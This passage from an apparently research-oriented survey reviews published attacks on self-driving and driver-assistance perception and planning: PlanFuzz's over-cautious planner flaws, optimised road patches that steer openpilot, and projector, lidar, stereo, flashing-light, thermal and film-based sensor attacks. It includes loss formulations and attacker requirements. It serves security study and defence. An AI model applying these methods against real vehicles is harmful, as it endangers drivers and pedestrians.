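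Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for excessive caution in planners of this kind. They reasoned that a fatal crash may destroy a company's reputation or business, so its engineers will tend to make the planner stop whenever there is doubt. An attacker could exploit this with ordinary objects that break no traffic rule. The researchers cite a video of a Waymo taxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking the road, although they could not confirm that the planner was at fault.

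To find such flaws automatically, a program needs to know when stopping is wrong. A car that stops for a box in its lane is behaving correctly. The researchers wrote rules that they call planning invariants, based on driving handbooks and common practice. Each names a situation, sets conditions for the surrounding objects, and states what the planner should do. One says that if a car is following its lane and every stationary object is completely outside that lane, the car should keep driving. In logical form,

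safe to drive → do not stop.

Any case that meets the conditions and still makes the car stop is a flaw.

Their tool, PlanFuzz, searches for these cases. It takes a recorded traffic situation, adds objects at random, and moves any that violate the conditions to the nearest permitted place. It then runs the planner. The planner usually keeps driving, so PlanFuzz uses the planner's code to measure how close each arrangement came to causing a stop. For example, if the planner declares a lane blocked when the free width is less than the car's width, PlanFuzz measures the difference between the two. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters and recombines them, and tries again.

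PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware, across eight driving situations. Eight of the flaws could keep the car from ever reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently. The ninth caused an emergency stop. All the flaws found in Apollo 5.0 were still present in version 6.0, then the latest. Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to over-cautious design and one to a probable programming error.

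The clearest case is in lane following, where Apollo 5.0 adds a fixed safety margin to every stationary object, wherever it is. If there are objects just outside a narrow lane on both sides, the margins extend into the lane and leave a gap narrower than the car. The planner then treats the empty lane as blocked. Autoware has the same flaw, with different code and a larger margin. In a simulation with the full Autoware system, the car stopped in front of two cardboard boxes beside the road and was still stopped half an hour later.

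Another flaw affects junctions where every driver must stop and wait their turn. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first, but its test for what is in the road is too loose, so it adds parked bicycles to the list and waits for them to leave. A third flaw can make Apollo abandon a lane change because it mistakes a car close behind in its own lane for one in the target lane.

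PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. It took 4.5 times as long without the measure of closeness, and 3.6 times as long without the step that keeps objects within the conditions. A general-purpose testing tool that feeds programs random variations of their input found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. But the researchers ran this comparison on situations in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so 46 seconds is the time it takes to find a flaw from a good starting point, not to test an unfamiliar planner.

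The tool can also miss flaws, because it tries only the roads and traffic in the recordings it starts from. It gives the planner the exact position and type of each object, so perception errors cannot be the cause of a stop, but a real car might not detect the objects in the same way. To check this for one flaw, the researchers drove a car by hand past a cardboard box and a bin in a car park and gave the recorded lidar data to Autoware. Its planner decided to stop in every frame.

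Wan and colleagues designed PlanFuzz for developers, so it needs the planner's source code to find flaws. Once it has found one, anyone who learns of the flaw can exploit it without the code. An attacker would need only two boxes and a narrow road to exploit the lane-following flaw. Developers therefore have reason to run such searches before the software is used on the road.

All three planners were built for high automation, and the consequences of an attack depend heavily on this. If an assisted car stopped for no reason, its driver could press the accelerator. SMIRK's developers, who could count on a driver, preferred a system that sometimes fails to brake over one that brakes needlessly. The developers of Apollo and Autoware could not count on a driver and preferred needless braking. An attacker who knows whether the designers expected a human at the wheel can guess which error the system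 is more likely to make.

Learned planners, which have no hand-written margins to search, have since become more common. Wan and colleagues expected that for these planners, the model's gradients could replace their measure of closeness. *Challenger*, the 2025 method described earlier for generating difficult traffic scenes, also uses the behaviour of other road users against end-to-end driving models, but it searches for crashes rather than needless stops.

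Only the programming error has an easy fix. Smaller margins would remove several of the other flaws, but engineers may have chosen the current margins to prevent collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down, since a slow car needs less room. They leave the design of these margins to future work because the right value also depends on the vehicle, the road and the surrounding traffic.

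## Patterns optimised against a known perception model

PlanFuzz could search a planner for flaws because programmers had written the planner's rules as code. A perception model has only weights, and nobody can find a weakness by reading them. But an attacker who has the weights can optimise a printed pattern step by step, using the calculation described earlier for adversarial examples.

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) used this method to hide people from a detector. For a pattern that has to work outdoors, the general problem is to choose the pattern P that minimises

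average over v of A(f(v(P))) + a × U(P) + b × C(P).

Here v is one set of viewing conditions (a distance, an angle and a light level), v(P) is the image the camera would record under them, and f is the perception model. A is the attack loss, a number that falls as the model's output approaches what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants to hide a pedestrian, A could be the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present.

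U is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, gives the usual formula:

U(P) = Σ over pixels p of (distance from p to the nearest printable colour)².

Pixels in printable colours add nothing to the penalty. Without it, the optimisation may settle on colours that print differently, and the pattern then loses its effect.

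C measures how conspicuous the pattern is, for instance by how much it differs from the surface it covers. The numbers a and b set how much attack strength the attacker will give up for a printable and inconspicuous pattern. Many attacks also penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera blurs fine detail.

### Why the attacker averages over views

Early adversarial examples fooled a model from one viewpoint but often stopped working after a small change of angle or light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method they called expectation over transformation, which includes these changes in the optimisation. At each step, the program draws a few random views, calculates how to improve the pattern in each, and applies the average improvement.

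"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes 1,000 photographs, each altered to make a classifier give one randomly chosen wrong label. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4% of random views of a photograph. The paper also describes a toy turtle, 3D-printed with an optimised surface, that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso received that label in 59 of 100.

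An attack on a moving car needs this more than an attack on a photograph does, because the pattern grows, shifts and changes shape in the image from one frame to the next. An example with made-up attack losses (lower is better for the attacker) shows what averaging changes:

| | Near | Middle | Far | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Pattern 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
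| Pattern 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

An attacker who optimises only for the near view will choose pattern 1, which fails at any other distance. Optimising for the average across views favours pattern 2, which still fails from far away. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) reports such gaps between views in practice and proposes optimising for the worst view, which would favour pattern 3. Against a car, pattern 2 may still be the better choice, because the attacker needs several successful frames in a row more than success at every distance.

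Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally has to be stronger, and so easier to see, to work across a wider range of views. Simulated views may also miss some outdoor conditions. For its attacks on stop signs, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) therefore added photographs of real signs at different distances, angles and light levels. Sun and colleagues still used the basic method of simulating different views, varying brightness, contrast, scale and blur when they optimised the steering patterns described earlier.

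### The Dirty Road Patch

All these methods assume that the pattern does not affect where the camera goes next. This is reasonable for a sign classifier but false for a system that steers. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that accounts for the pattern's effect on the camera's path.

The researchers attacked the lane centring in openpilot 0.7.0, which comma.ai released in December 2019. In that version, a neural network detected the left and right lane lines, other software drew a desired path between them, and a controller calculated the steering angle needed to follow it. The attack pattern imitates dirt on a repaired section of road. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the lane-centring software and knew a few vehicle dimensions that manufacturers publish.

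Fooling the network in one frame has almost no effect. The software allows the steering angle to change by only 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step, so it can change by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives. Even if the controller commands 90°, a car travelling at 72 km/h moves sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres in that time. The pattern therefore has to fool the network in successive frames so that the error builds up.

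But each steering error changes what the camera sees next. If the car turns slightly left, the following frame shows the road from further left and at a different angle, and the patch appears somewhere else in the image. The sequence is a loop:

frame(t) = view of the road and P from position(t)

steering(t) = lane centring(frame(t))

position(t+1) = motion model(position(t), steering(t)),

where the position includes the car's heading and speed. The motion model is a standard set of equations that treats the car as a bicycle, with one wheel at the front and one at the back.

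Real test drives would have been far too slow for an optimisation with thousands of steps, so Sato and colleagues used a single recording of the road without a patch. They converted each frame to a view from above, inserted the pattern, shifted and rotated the image by as much as the car would have strayed, and converted it back to the driver's view. The result is distorted at the edges, but the network uses only the middle. They again averaged over views, this time by adding random errors to the car's position around the path that the attack produces, so that the pattern would still work if the motion model was slightly wrong.

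A second difficulty was that the steering calculation is not differentiable, which means that the attacker can't trace a change in steering back to individual pixels. The researchers replaced the steering angle with something they could trace, the slope of the desired path. If d is the distance ahead,

path(d) = ½ × (left line(d) + right line(d)),

and the attack loss is, in simplified form,

−(sum of the path's slopes towards the chosen side, over all points and all frames).

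Minimising it bends the detected lane to that side, and the controller follows.

To keep the patch inconspicuous, they allowed only grey tones, kept the dirt dimmer than the lane lines, and repainted any line the patch covered. Later attacks have gone further in disguising the pattern. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, which uses natural-looking posters on the road surface to make detectors report objects that aren't there.

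### Against the driver's reaction time

The driver of an assisted car is supposed to take over when something goes wrong, so Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, before the driver could be expected to react. This meant moving 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The 2.5 seconds come from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. British guidance uses three seconds.

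The researchers took 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives in California, half on highways, and tried to steer the car both left and right in each. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 cases with the faintest pattern and in all 80 with each of two stronger patterns. It took about 0.9 seconds on average. The researchers simulated the car's movement with the same motion model they had used to design the patches, which favours the attack. When they added position errors averaging a metre, the attack still succeeded in 95% of cases.

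The time limit is less well supported than the measurement. It is the time drivers take to brake for a hazard they have seen, and the researchers argue that someone supervising automatic steering is unlikely to be quicker. They cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working. However, a driver with both hands on the wheel might feel it turn and resist at once. The consequences of touching a lane line also depend on what is beside the lane.

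A driver might also see the patch in advance and take over. In an online survey of 100 people, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane when the patch had one of the two fainter patterns, about the same share as for a clean road patch. For the most visible pattern, the share stayed below 25% even just before the attack took effect. The participants judged still images, so the survey is only a rough guide to what they would do at the wheel.

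### A patch for one frame and a patch for a path

To find out what the feedback loop contributed, Sato and colleagues made a second kind of patch using the older method. They used the same lane-bending loss and averaged over many positions and angles, but optimised the patch for a single frame. The longest single-frame patches succeeded in 50% of cases, compared with 100% for patches of the same length designed around the car's path. The shortest single-frame patches never succeeded, while the shortest path-based patches succeeded in 66% of cases.

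Averaging over random views optimises a pattern for many positions that the car will never occupy, while the loop concentrates on positions the car will pass through if the attack is working. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the successful patch was also optimised over many frames. A pattern optimised over all the frames of an undisturbed drive would have separated the two effects, but the two alternatives tested did not include one.

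The other alternative was to draw a white line across the lane. Researchers at Tencent had earlier misled a Tesla with white stickers on a stretch of road that had no lane lines. On roads with lane lines, the best drawn line beat the single-frame patch at every length, with success rates from 2.5% to about 54%. The patch, optimised for the wrong quantity, therefore did worse than a line that required no knowledge of the model's weights, although that line was chosen by trying every possible one. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also found drawn lines less effective than the road patch, but describes them as the more severe threat because they are much easier to apply.

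The successful patch required knowledge of both the perception model and the rest of the system, including the controller and its steering limit. The extra knowledge seems to have helped, as it did in Wang and colleagues' attacks on object detectors.

The exact weights mattered too. When the researchers optimised a new patch for each of three openpilot models with different designs, the method worked in at least 90% of cases for each model. A patch made for one model worked on the others 63% of the time on average. These were successive versions of the same product, so the 63% figure is little guide to how well a patch would work on another manufacturer's car.

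### Print, simulator and car

Sato and colleagues could not legally put a patch on a public road and had no access to a private test track, so they divided the attack into parts and tested each separately.

| Test | Pattern | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale model, 1:12 | Printed on paper | None; openpilot's camera on a tripod | Software asked for 24.5° of steering to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
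| Driving simulator | Digital | Simulated, running openpilot 0.6.6 | Collision with a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions |
| Dead-end road | None; false lane data fed into the software | Toyota Camry with openpilot, at 45 km/h | Hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the attack |

The scale-model test showed that the pattern still worked when printed and viewed through a real lens. The steering request was within 5% of the designed 23.4°, and it stayed above 20° under 12 kinds of lighting. The camera's automatic exposure helped the attacker by evening out changes in light. But the brightest condition matched an overcast midday. The researchers did not test direct sunlight, which is around a hundred times brighter and also casts shadows.

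In the Camry runs, the lane-departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same incorrect lane detection. The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. The researchers suggest that Toyota had set the braking to act only when a crash is almost certain. The test barrier was cardboard, which reflects radar poorly, so a real barrier might have produced a different result.

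The researchers acknowledge that no experiment combined a printed patch, a moving car and a human driver. Each step of the attack worked when they tested it alone. The evidence is weakest for the step from a printed patch to a moving car, where vibration, sunlight and worn asphalt would act together.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, examined why openpilot's confidence weighting did not protect it. The network predicted a path directly as well as the two lane lines, and the planner averaged all three, weighting each by the network's confidence in it. Near the patch, confidence in the lane lines fell sharply, so the planner gave more weight to the predicted path, which the patch had also bent. The design relied on the path being sound when the lines were doubtful, although both came from the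 same network and the same image. Jiao and colleagues used the fall in confidence to trigger a defence, covered later.

### What has changed in openpilot

comma.ai has since replaced almost everything the attack relied on. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the company's announcement of its 2026 release, the driving models it has shipped since 2021 are trained end to end and do not refer to lane lines. In 2025, version 0.10 replaced the hand-coded controller calculations with a plan learned from a world model, a neural network that predicts how the road scene will change in response to steering and acceleration. For version 0.11, the world model generated the training videos as well. The software still detects lane lines, but only to show them on the screen.

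Bending the detected lines would therefore not by itself steer a current version, but the model may still be vulnerable to optimised patterns. Sato and colleagues needed their lane-bending loss because they could not trace the steering back to the pixels. A network that outputs the driving plan could give an attacker who has the weights a more direct target. During training, comma.ai also disturbs the simulated car with steering errors and delays so that the model learns to recover. That might weaken an attack that depends on small deviations adding up, but random disturbances are easier to correct than a pattern designed to keep pushing the car one way.

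Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested openpilot in the CARLA driving simulator on roads with natural distractions such as shadows, tyre marks and damaged surfaces. Damaged road pushed the car past the same limit of 0.285 metres in 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames, and tyre marks sent it into a wall. Nobody had optimised these distractions against the model, so the results are evidence of general fragility but don't show how much knowing the weights helps an attacker. The researchers also describe openpilot as a conventional lane-detection system, which fits the older versions better than version 0.11.

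The limit may be too easy to exceed. LMDrive, another system they tested, exceeded it in 11% of runs with no distraction. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason in words, uses a stricter measure. It subtracts the drift seen in undisturbed runs and requires the remaining deviation to last for several steps, because counting a momentary deviation can overstate an attack's success.

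*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) optimised patterns against Supercombo, an openpilot model, to distort its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. The researchers digitally placed the patterns over that vehicle in recorded video. The effect was strongest at close range, where one method produced an average error of almost 30 metres, compared with about 7 metres at longer range. Random patterns had little effect. Version 0.11 of openpilot still uses detection of the vehicle ahead as a fallback for speed control. However, the video was fixed, so a wrong distance could not make the car brake or speed up and change the next frame.

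Neither experiment tests a pattern optimised to steer version 0.11 off its path. Results for other end-to-end models, covered later, are mixed. Bouzidi and colleagues found that one planner highly vulnerable to digital changes lost at most 3.3% of its driving score to a patch designed to work in every scene. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), also covered later, tests complete driving systems in CARLA.

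## Weak assumptions in cameras, lidar and image processing

An attacker who optimises a pattern against a perception model needs that model's weights or a close substitute. An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the sensor and its software are turning light into data. The perception model then receives a false scene and may process it correctly.

Every sensor design relies on assumptions about the physical world, for example that the light does not change while a camera takes a picture. Sensors of the same type usually share these assumptions, so an attacker may be able to learn them from a textbook.

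### Signs without depth

The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on unit with a windscreen camera and a small display. It reads speed-limit signs and warns the driver, but cannot steer or brake. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it could tell a real sign from a picture of one. The researchers projected signs onto a screen and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The unit accepted signs in every colour they tried, including black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes. It seemed to accept anything that looked like a sign, without checking for depth.

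The researchers then drove through a town while a drone carried the projector. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, the display showed 90. A projection lasting a fraction of a second was enough, and the attack worked best in the evening and at night. They also concluded that the unit misreads impossible speed limits as similar real ones. Their results only partly support this, because the unit read 69 as 60 and 88 as 80 but ignored 15 of the 21 values they tried.

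In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) used print instead of a projector. They imagined an attacker who breaks into a printing house's computer and alters an advertisement before it goes on the back of a bus. They changed one winning number in a lottery advertisement from 35 to 30, then attached the print to a car in a closed car park and followed it. The Mobileye unit displayed a 30 km/h limit. It also displayed a 50 km/h limit, which it took from an unaltered number in the advertisement. Nassi and colleagues mention other accidental cases, including a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

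Both experiments produced a wrong number on a display, which a driver could ignore. The result was more serious in an earlier study that the researchers cite, where a stop sign that appeared for a split second on a digital billboard made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the road. The Mobileye tests cover one model of add-on unit and are weak evidence about newer systems built into cars.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

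One remedy the *MobilBye* researchers suggested was to add a sensor that measures depth. A stereo camera does this with two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in clearly different places in the left and right images, and a distant one in almost the same place. Software finds the matching spots, measures the shift d between them in pixels, and calculates

distance = f × B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses.

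The method assumes that each spot in one image has a single best match in the other. *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out why a repeating pattern makes this false. Let C(d) measure how badly the two images disagree at shift d. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(d) ≈ C(d + n × s) for every whole number n,

and several distances fit about equally well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that f × B is 120 and the true shift is 12 pixels, so the object is 10 metres away. If the pattern repeats every 6 pixels, shifts of 6 and 18 also match, which would put the object at 20 metres or at 6.7 metres.

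Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used this ambiguity to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h.

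According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer than it was. The danger is that a car stops needlessly with traffic behind it. An obstacle that seemed 20 metres too far away could be worse, because the car might brake too late, but the reported braking test does not cover this.

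The two studies differ on how easy the attack is. Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that simple repeating patterns are enough, and the university adds that a small, well-placed one will do. In *DepthVanish*, a plain repeated patch barely changed the result, with the model estimating 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. The researchers had to optimise the pattern's structure to get a useful effect. The matching method and the pattern probably both matter, so a given pattern may not make a stereo camera fail, even though the equation above explains why one can.

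### Lidar and the missing signature

Lidar measures distance more directly, from the echo of a laser pulse:

distance = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo. Basic designs assume that any light arriving while the sensor listens is its own echo. An attacker with a laser of the same wavelength can make this false, but has to be precise to place a false object. An error of one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) moves a false point by 15 centimetres.

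Older lidars fired their pulses in a fixed sequence, which made it possible to place false points precisely. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced an existing attack on a Velodyne VLP-16, a common research lidar, and showed that an attacker could choose where false points appeared. *You Can't See Me* (2022) notes that manufacturers' datasheets often give the rotation speed and firing sequence an attacker needs. Its attack hid real objects from the lidar by creating false echoes closer than the lidar's minimum distance, so that the genuine echoes were lost. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a method in which the attacker records a real object with a lidar of the same model and replays the recording to the target.

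Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random or give them a recognisable signature, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with each other. The features also help against false objects, because a timing error of a millionth of a second moves a point by 150 metres. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack on lidar-based positioning that requires a known scan pattern, and states that the attack may have limited effect on lidars with these features.

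An attacker who only wants to hide objects can use a high-frequency removal attack, which sends far more pulses than the lidar does and does not need to be synchronised with it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise. The false points look no different from real ones, so software cannot simply filter them out.

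Newer lidar defences, such as randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting, give only partial protection. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks could still succeed more than 35% of the time on industry-grade detectors when the lidar randomised its timing, and that some attack pulses can match a fingerprint by chance. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which proposes a more secure lidar chip, reports that attacks adapted to timing fingerprints still work.

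*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used mirrors to deceive a lidar, a cheaper method than using a laser. Lidar relies on light travelling straight out and straight back, but a mirror sends the pulse elsewhere, so the sensor may miss it and report a reflected object as if it were behind the mirror. Fingerprints should not help, because the returning light is the lidar's own.

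Lidar attacks matter less than camera attacks for driver assistance, since many cars with driver assistance have no lidar, but they matter more for systems that use it, such as Drive Pilot.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A road at night can contain both headlights and unlit verges, which is more contrast than a camera can record in one exposure. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merge them into one picture. This technique, called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, assumes that the light stays steady from one exposure to the next.

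Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, break this assumption by flashing a lamp at the camera, an attack they call FLASH. Let X₁ to Xₙ be what the exposures would normally record, and Q₁ to Qₙ the extra light that reaches each of them. The camera then produces

picture = merge(X₁ + Q₁, …, Xₙ + Qₙ).

A steady lamp, like any bright object in the scene, adds light to each exposure in proportion to the exposure's length. A flashing lamp may flood one exposure and miss another, so the exposures record inconsistent versions of the same scene. Cameras differ in how their software merges these exposures, and some produced a darker picture even though the attacker had added light.

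The researchers tested seven cameras indoors and compared the attack with steady light of the same strength and with flashes at random frequencies. Under attack, half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, as were 33.7% of a Wyze security camera's frames. The Wyze camera also turned on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does when visibility is poor, in all ten attack trials and in none of the trials with the other two kinds of light. Four other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places.

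These darkening rates overstate the attack's effect because they compare it with a brightly lit scene. On the researchers' scale, the Wyze camera's median brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with steady light and 9.0 under attack, so the attacked picture was only slightly darker than one taken with no lamp. Merging exposures cannot be the only cause of the darkening, because the seventh camera did not merge them and more than a quarter of its frames were still at least 50% darker than under either kind of comparison light. However, the most extreme darkening occurred on cameras that merge exposures or probably do.

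The eighth platform was the comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot. The researchers parked a car outdoors with the lamp three metres in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, a traffic cone appeared at least 50% darker, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. The overall picture became brighter, and glare affected a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian instead. With an object ahead, openpilot's screen displayed a blocked path in red when there was no attack, but no path during the attack.

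This result is the closest to driver assistance, but it also has the weakest comparison. The lamp was either flashing or off, so an ordinary bright lamp three metres away might have had much the same effect. The researchers did not observe openpilot's internal state, and the car was not moving. In their simulations, the effect was strong only at night and fell sharply beyond about ten metres, a distance a car at 108 km/h covers in a third of a second. An attacker at the roadside would therefore have little time, though one in a slow vehicle ahead would have more.

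### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect the heat that people and animals give off, so they work in darkness and fog. Several self-driving companies use them, and Veoneer supplies one for the 2021 Cadillac Escalade. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weak assumptions in how these cameras produce an image. They tested three cameras and three object detectors, using a cheap commercial heat lamp whose radiation people cannot see.

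The first weakness is in contrast adjustment. A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of heat levels, but the perception model usually receives an image with only 256. Software normally gives more of these levels to the temperatures that need them. In scenes with widely varying temperatures, the researchers found, it can fall back on something close to simple scaling:

output = 255 × (raw value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

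A single hot object raises the highest value in the image and compresses the other values into a narrower output range. In an example with made-up numbers, a scene ranges from 6,000 to 8,000, and a pedestrian who measures 7,500 gets an output of 191. With a heater in view that measures 16,000, the same pedestrian drops to 38 and nearly disappears into the background. This happens wherever the pedestrian stands, because the scaling applies to the whole image.

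In tests on a car at 40 km/h, with a pedestrian standing beside the lamp, all three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from one camera. They missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of images from the second camera and 43% to 78% from the third. The weakness appears only in scenes that meet a certain condition. At one typical camera setting, 19% of the images in a standard collection of road scenes met it. In the night-time crossing tests, the researchers set one camera so that the condition was always met.

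The second weakness is in calibration. A thermal sensor's readings drift, so the camera re-estimates each pixel's error every few minutes and subtracts it. This correction rests on the assumption that the scene keeps changing, so any warmth that stays on one pixel must be drift. If a hot object remains in view while the car is stationary, the camera treats its heat as error and keeps subtracting it after the object has gone, which leaves a dark patch in the object's shape. When the heat source had a human outline, the detectors reported a pedestrian.

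The false pedestrian lasted until the next calibration, minutes after the attack ended. As the car drove 500 metres at 40 km/h, the detectors reported the false pedestrian in at least 91.8% of images from one camera, 83.6% from another and 55.1% from the third. However, the researchers placed the lamp only half a metre from two of the cameras and three metres from the other to produce the patch. They suggest that a larger hot surface could work from farther away.

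The third weakness is that a hot object reflects inside the lens and creates a second image, or ghost, on the opposite side of the picture. In an ordinary camera, the aperture makes these ghosts polygonal, but in a thermal camera they keep the shape of the object. When nothing moved, human-shaped ghosts fooled the three detectors in 61% to 100% of images. At only 2.5 km/h, the rates fell to 76%, 28% and 24%, which makes this the least practical of the three attacks.

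Adding an ordinary camera to the thermal one did not prevent these attacks. Ghosts added to recorded thermal images fooled two models that combine thermal and visible light in up to 91.1% and 98% of cases, even though the visible images were clean. None of the experiments connected the detectors to a car's brakes, so all of these figures measure only how often the attacks fooled the models.

### Films over the sensor window

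Cameras and lidars also rely on the assumption that light reaches them from an object's actual direction. In August 2026, a group from Munich presented an attack on this assumption, called a perspective-shift attack, at the vehicle-security conference VehicleSec. The attacker covers the sensor's window with a particular kind of tape, as Laskov (2026) describes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*.

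A film that bent light by just one degree would make an object 50 metres away appear almost 0.9 metres to the side of its true position. That is enough to place a car at the edge of the wrong lane, even though the perception model would still recognise the car correctly.

The attacker has to touch the vehicle just once, from outside. Laskov points out that drivers seldom check their sensors for tape. He gives no success rates, so his account is better evidence that the method exists than that it works reliably on the road.

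### Knowledge, access, range and duration

The attacks differ widely in what they demand of the attacker.

| Attack | Design information needed | Access and range | Duration of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom sign | How the unit reacts, which anyone who buys one can find out | Projection or print in the camera's view; the Mobileye unit read signs from about 5 to 16 metres | While the sign is in view |
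| Pulsed light | That the camera merges exposures | Lamp facing the camera at night, within about 10 metres | While the lamp flashes |
| Repeating pattern | That the camera is stereo; its geometry for precise control | Pattern on or projected onto an obstacle | While the pattern is in view; half a second triggered braking |
| Heat source hiding a pedestrian | Image-processing details, often in datasheets | Heater in view; still halved a pedestrian's brightness at 20 metres | While the heater is in view |
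| Heat source leaving a false pedestrian | As above, and how often the camera recalibrates | Heater 0.5 to 3 metres from a stationary car | Minutes after the heater has gone |
| Optical film | The type and position of the sensor | Contact with the outside of the car | Until someone removes the film |
| False lidar object | The exact firing sequence and scan pattern | Laser aimed at the sensor | While the laser stays on target |
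| Erased lidar object | The laser's wavelength | Laser aimed at the sensor | While the laser stays on target |

Of these attacks, only creating a false lidar object depends closely on the particular product, and newer designs have done more to prevent it than the others. Most of the others require the attacker to know what type of sensor the car has and perhaps to practise on a similar one. Keeping the design secret therefore offers little protection, and less than changing the weak assumption, as randomised lidar timing did. Similarly, Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to work on newer image sensors that capture bright and dark areas at the same time.

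These attacks require less knowledge of the system's design, but most attackers have to bring equipment within a few metres of the car or keep it aimed at a sensor. Prints and films are exceptions, because they work after the attacker has left.

Nobody seems to be using these attacks on cars in ordinary use. In the programme of the same conference, USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the security executive André Weimerskirch writes that confirmed incidents remain largely limited to vehicle theft and the unauthorised tuning of engine chips. But several of these failures also happen without an attacker, so manufacturers have a safety reason to fix them. Flickering LED lamps can disturb merged exposures, striped fences can mislead stereo cameras, and hot exhausts can leave false shapes in thermal images.

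## Attacks on end-to-end and reasoning driving models

An end-to-end driving model uses the same kinds of camera as a staged system, so it relies on the same weak assumptions about light and depth. In a staged system, engineers can check the detections, tracks and plan separately, for instance with a rule that rejects a track if a van jumps three metres sideways between frames. An end-to-end model may compute similar information internally, but as thousands of numbers with no agreed meaning, so there are few places to apply such a rule. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which end-to-end models have fewer components but give less insight into why the car does what it does.

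The same design can also give an attacker who has the weights a more direct target than the staged version of openpilot that Sato and colleagues attacked. *AD²* (2026), which proposes a detector for attacks on end-to-end models, notes that these models are differentiable from sensor data to output, which lets developers train the whole model at once. One model also controls both steering and speed, so a single disturbance can affect both. *UniAda* showed this with one subtle pattern added to every frame of a recorded drive.

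Many of these models produce a path, which ordinary control software then follows. Some output the path as a series of points, while others score a list of candidate paths and pick the best. A vision-language-action (VLA) model builds on a language model, takes text as well as images, and outputs a path, sometimes with a written explanation such as "slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle".

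Some driver-assistance systems on the road use end-to-end models. comma.ai says it has shipped them in openpilot since 2021, and Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving describe a single end-to-end network for city streets. NVIDIA announced its Alpamayo VLA models in 2026 as open-source tools for developing autonomous vehicles.

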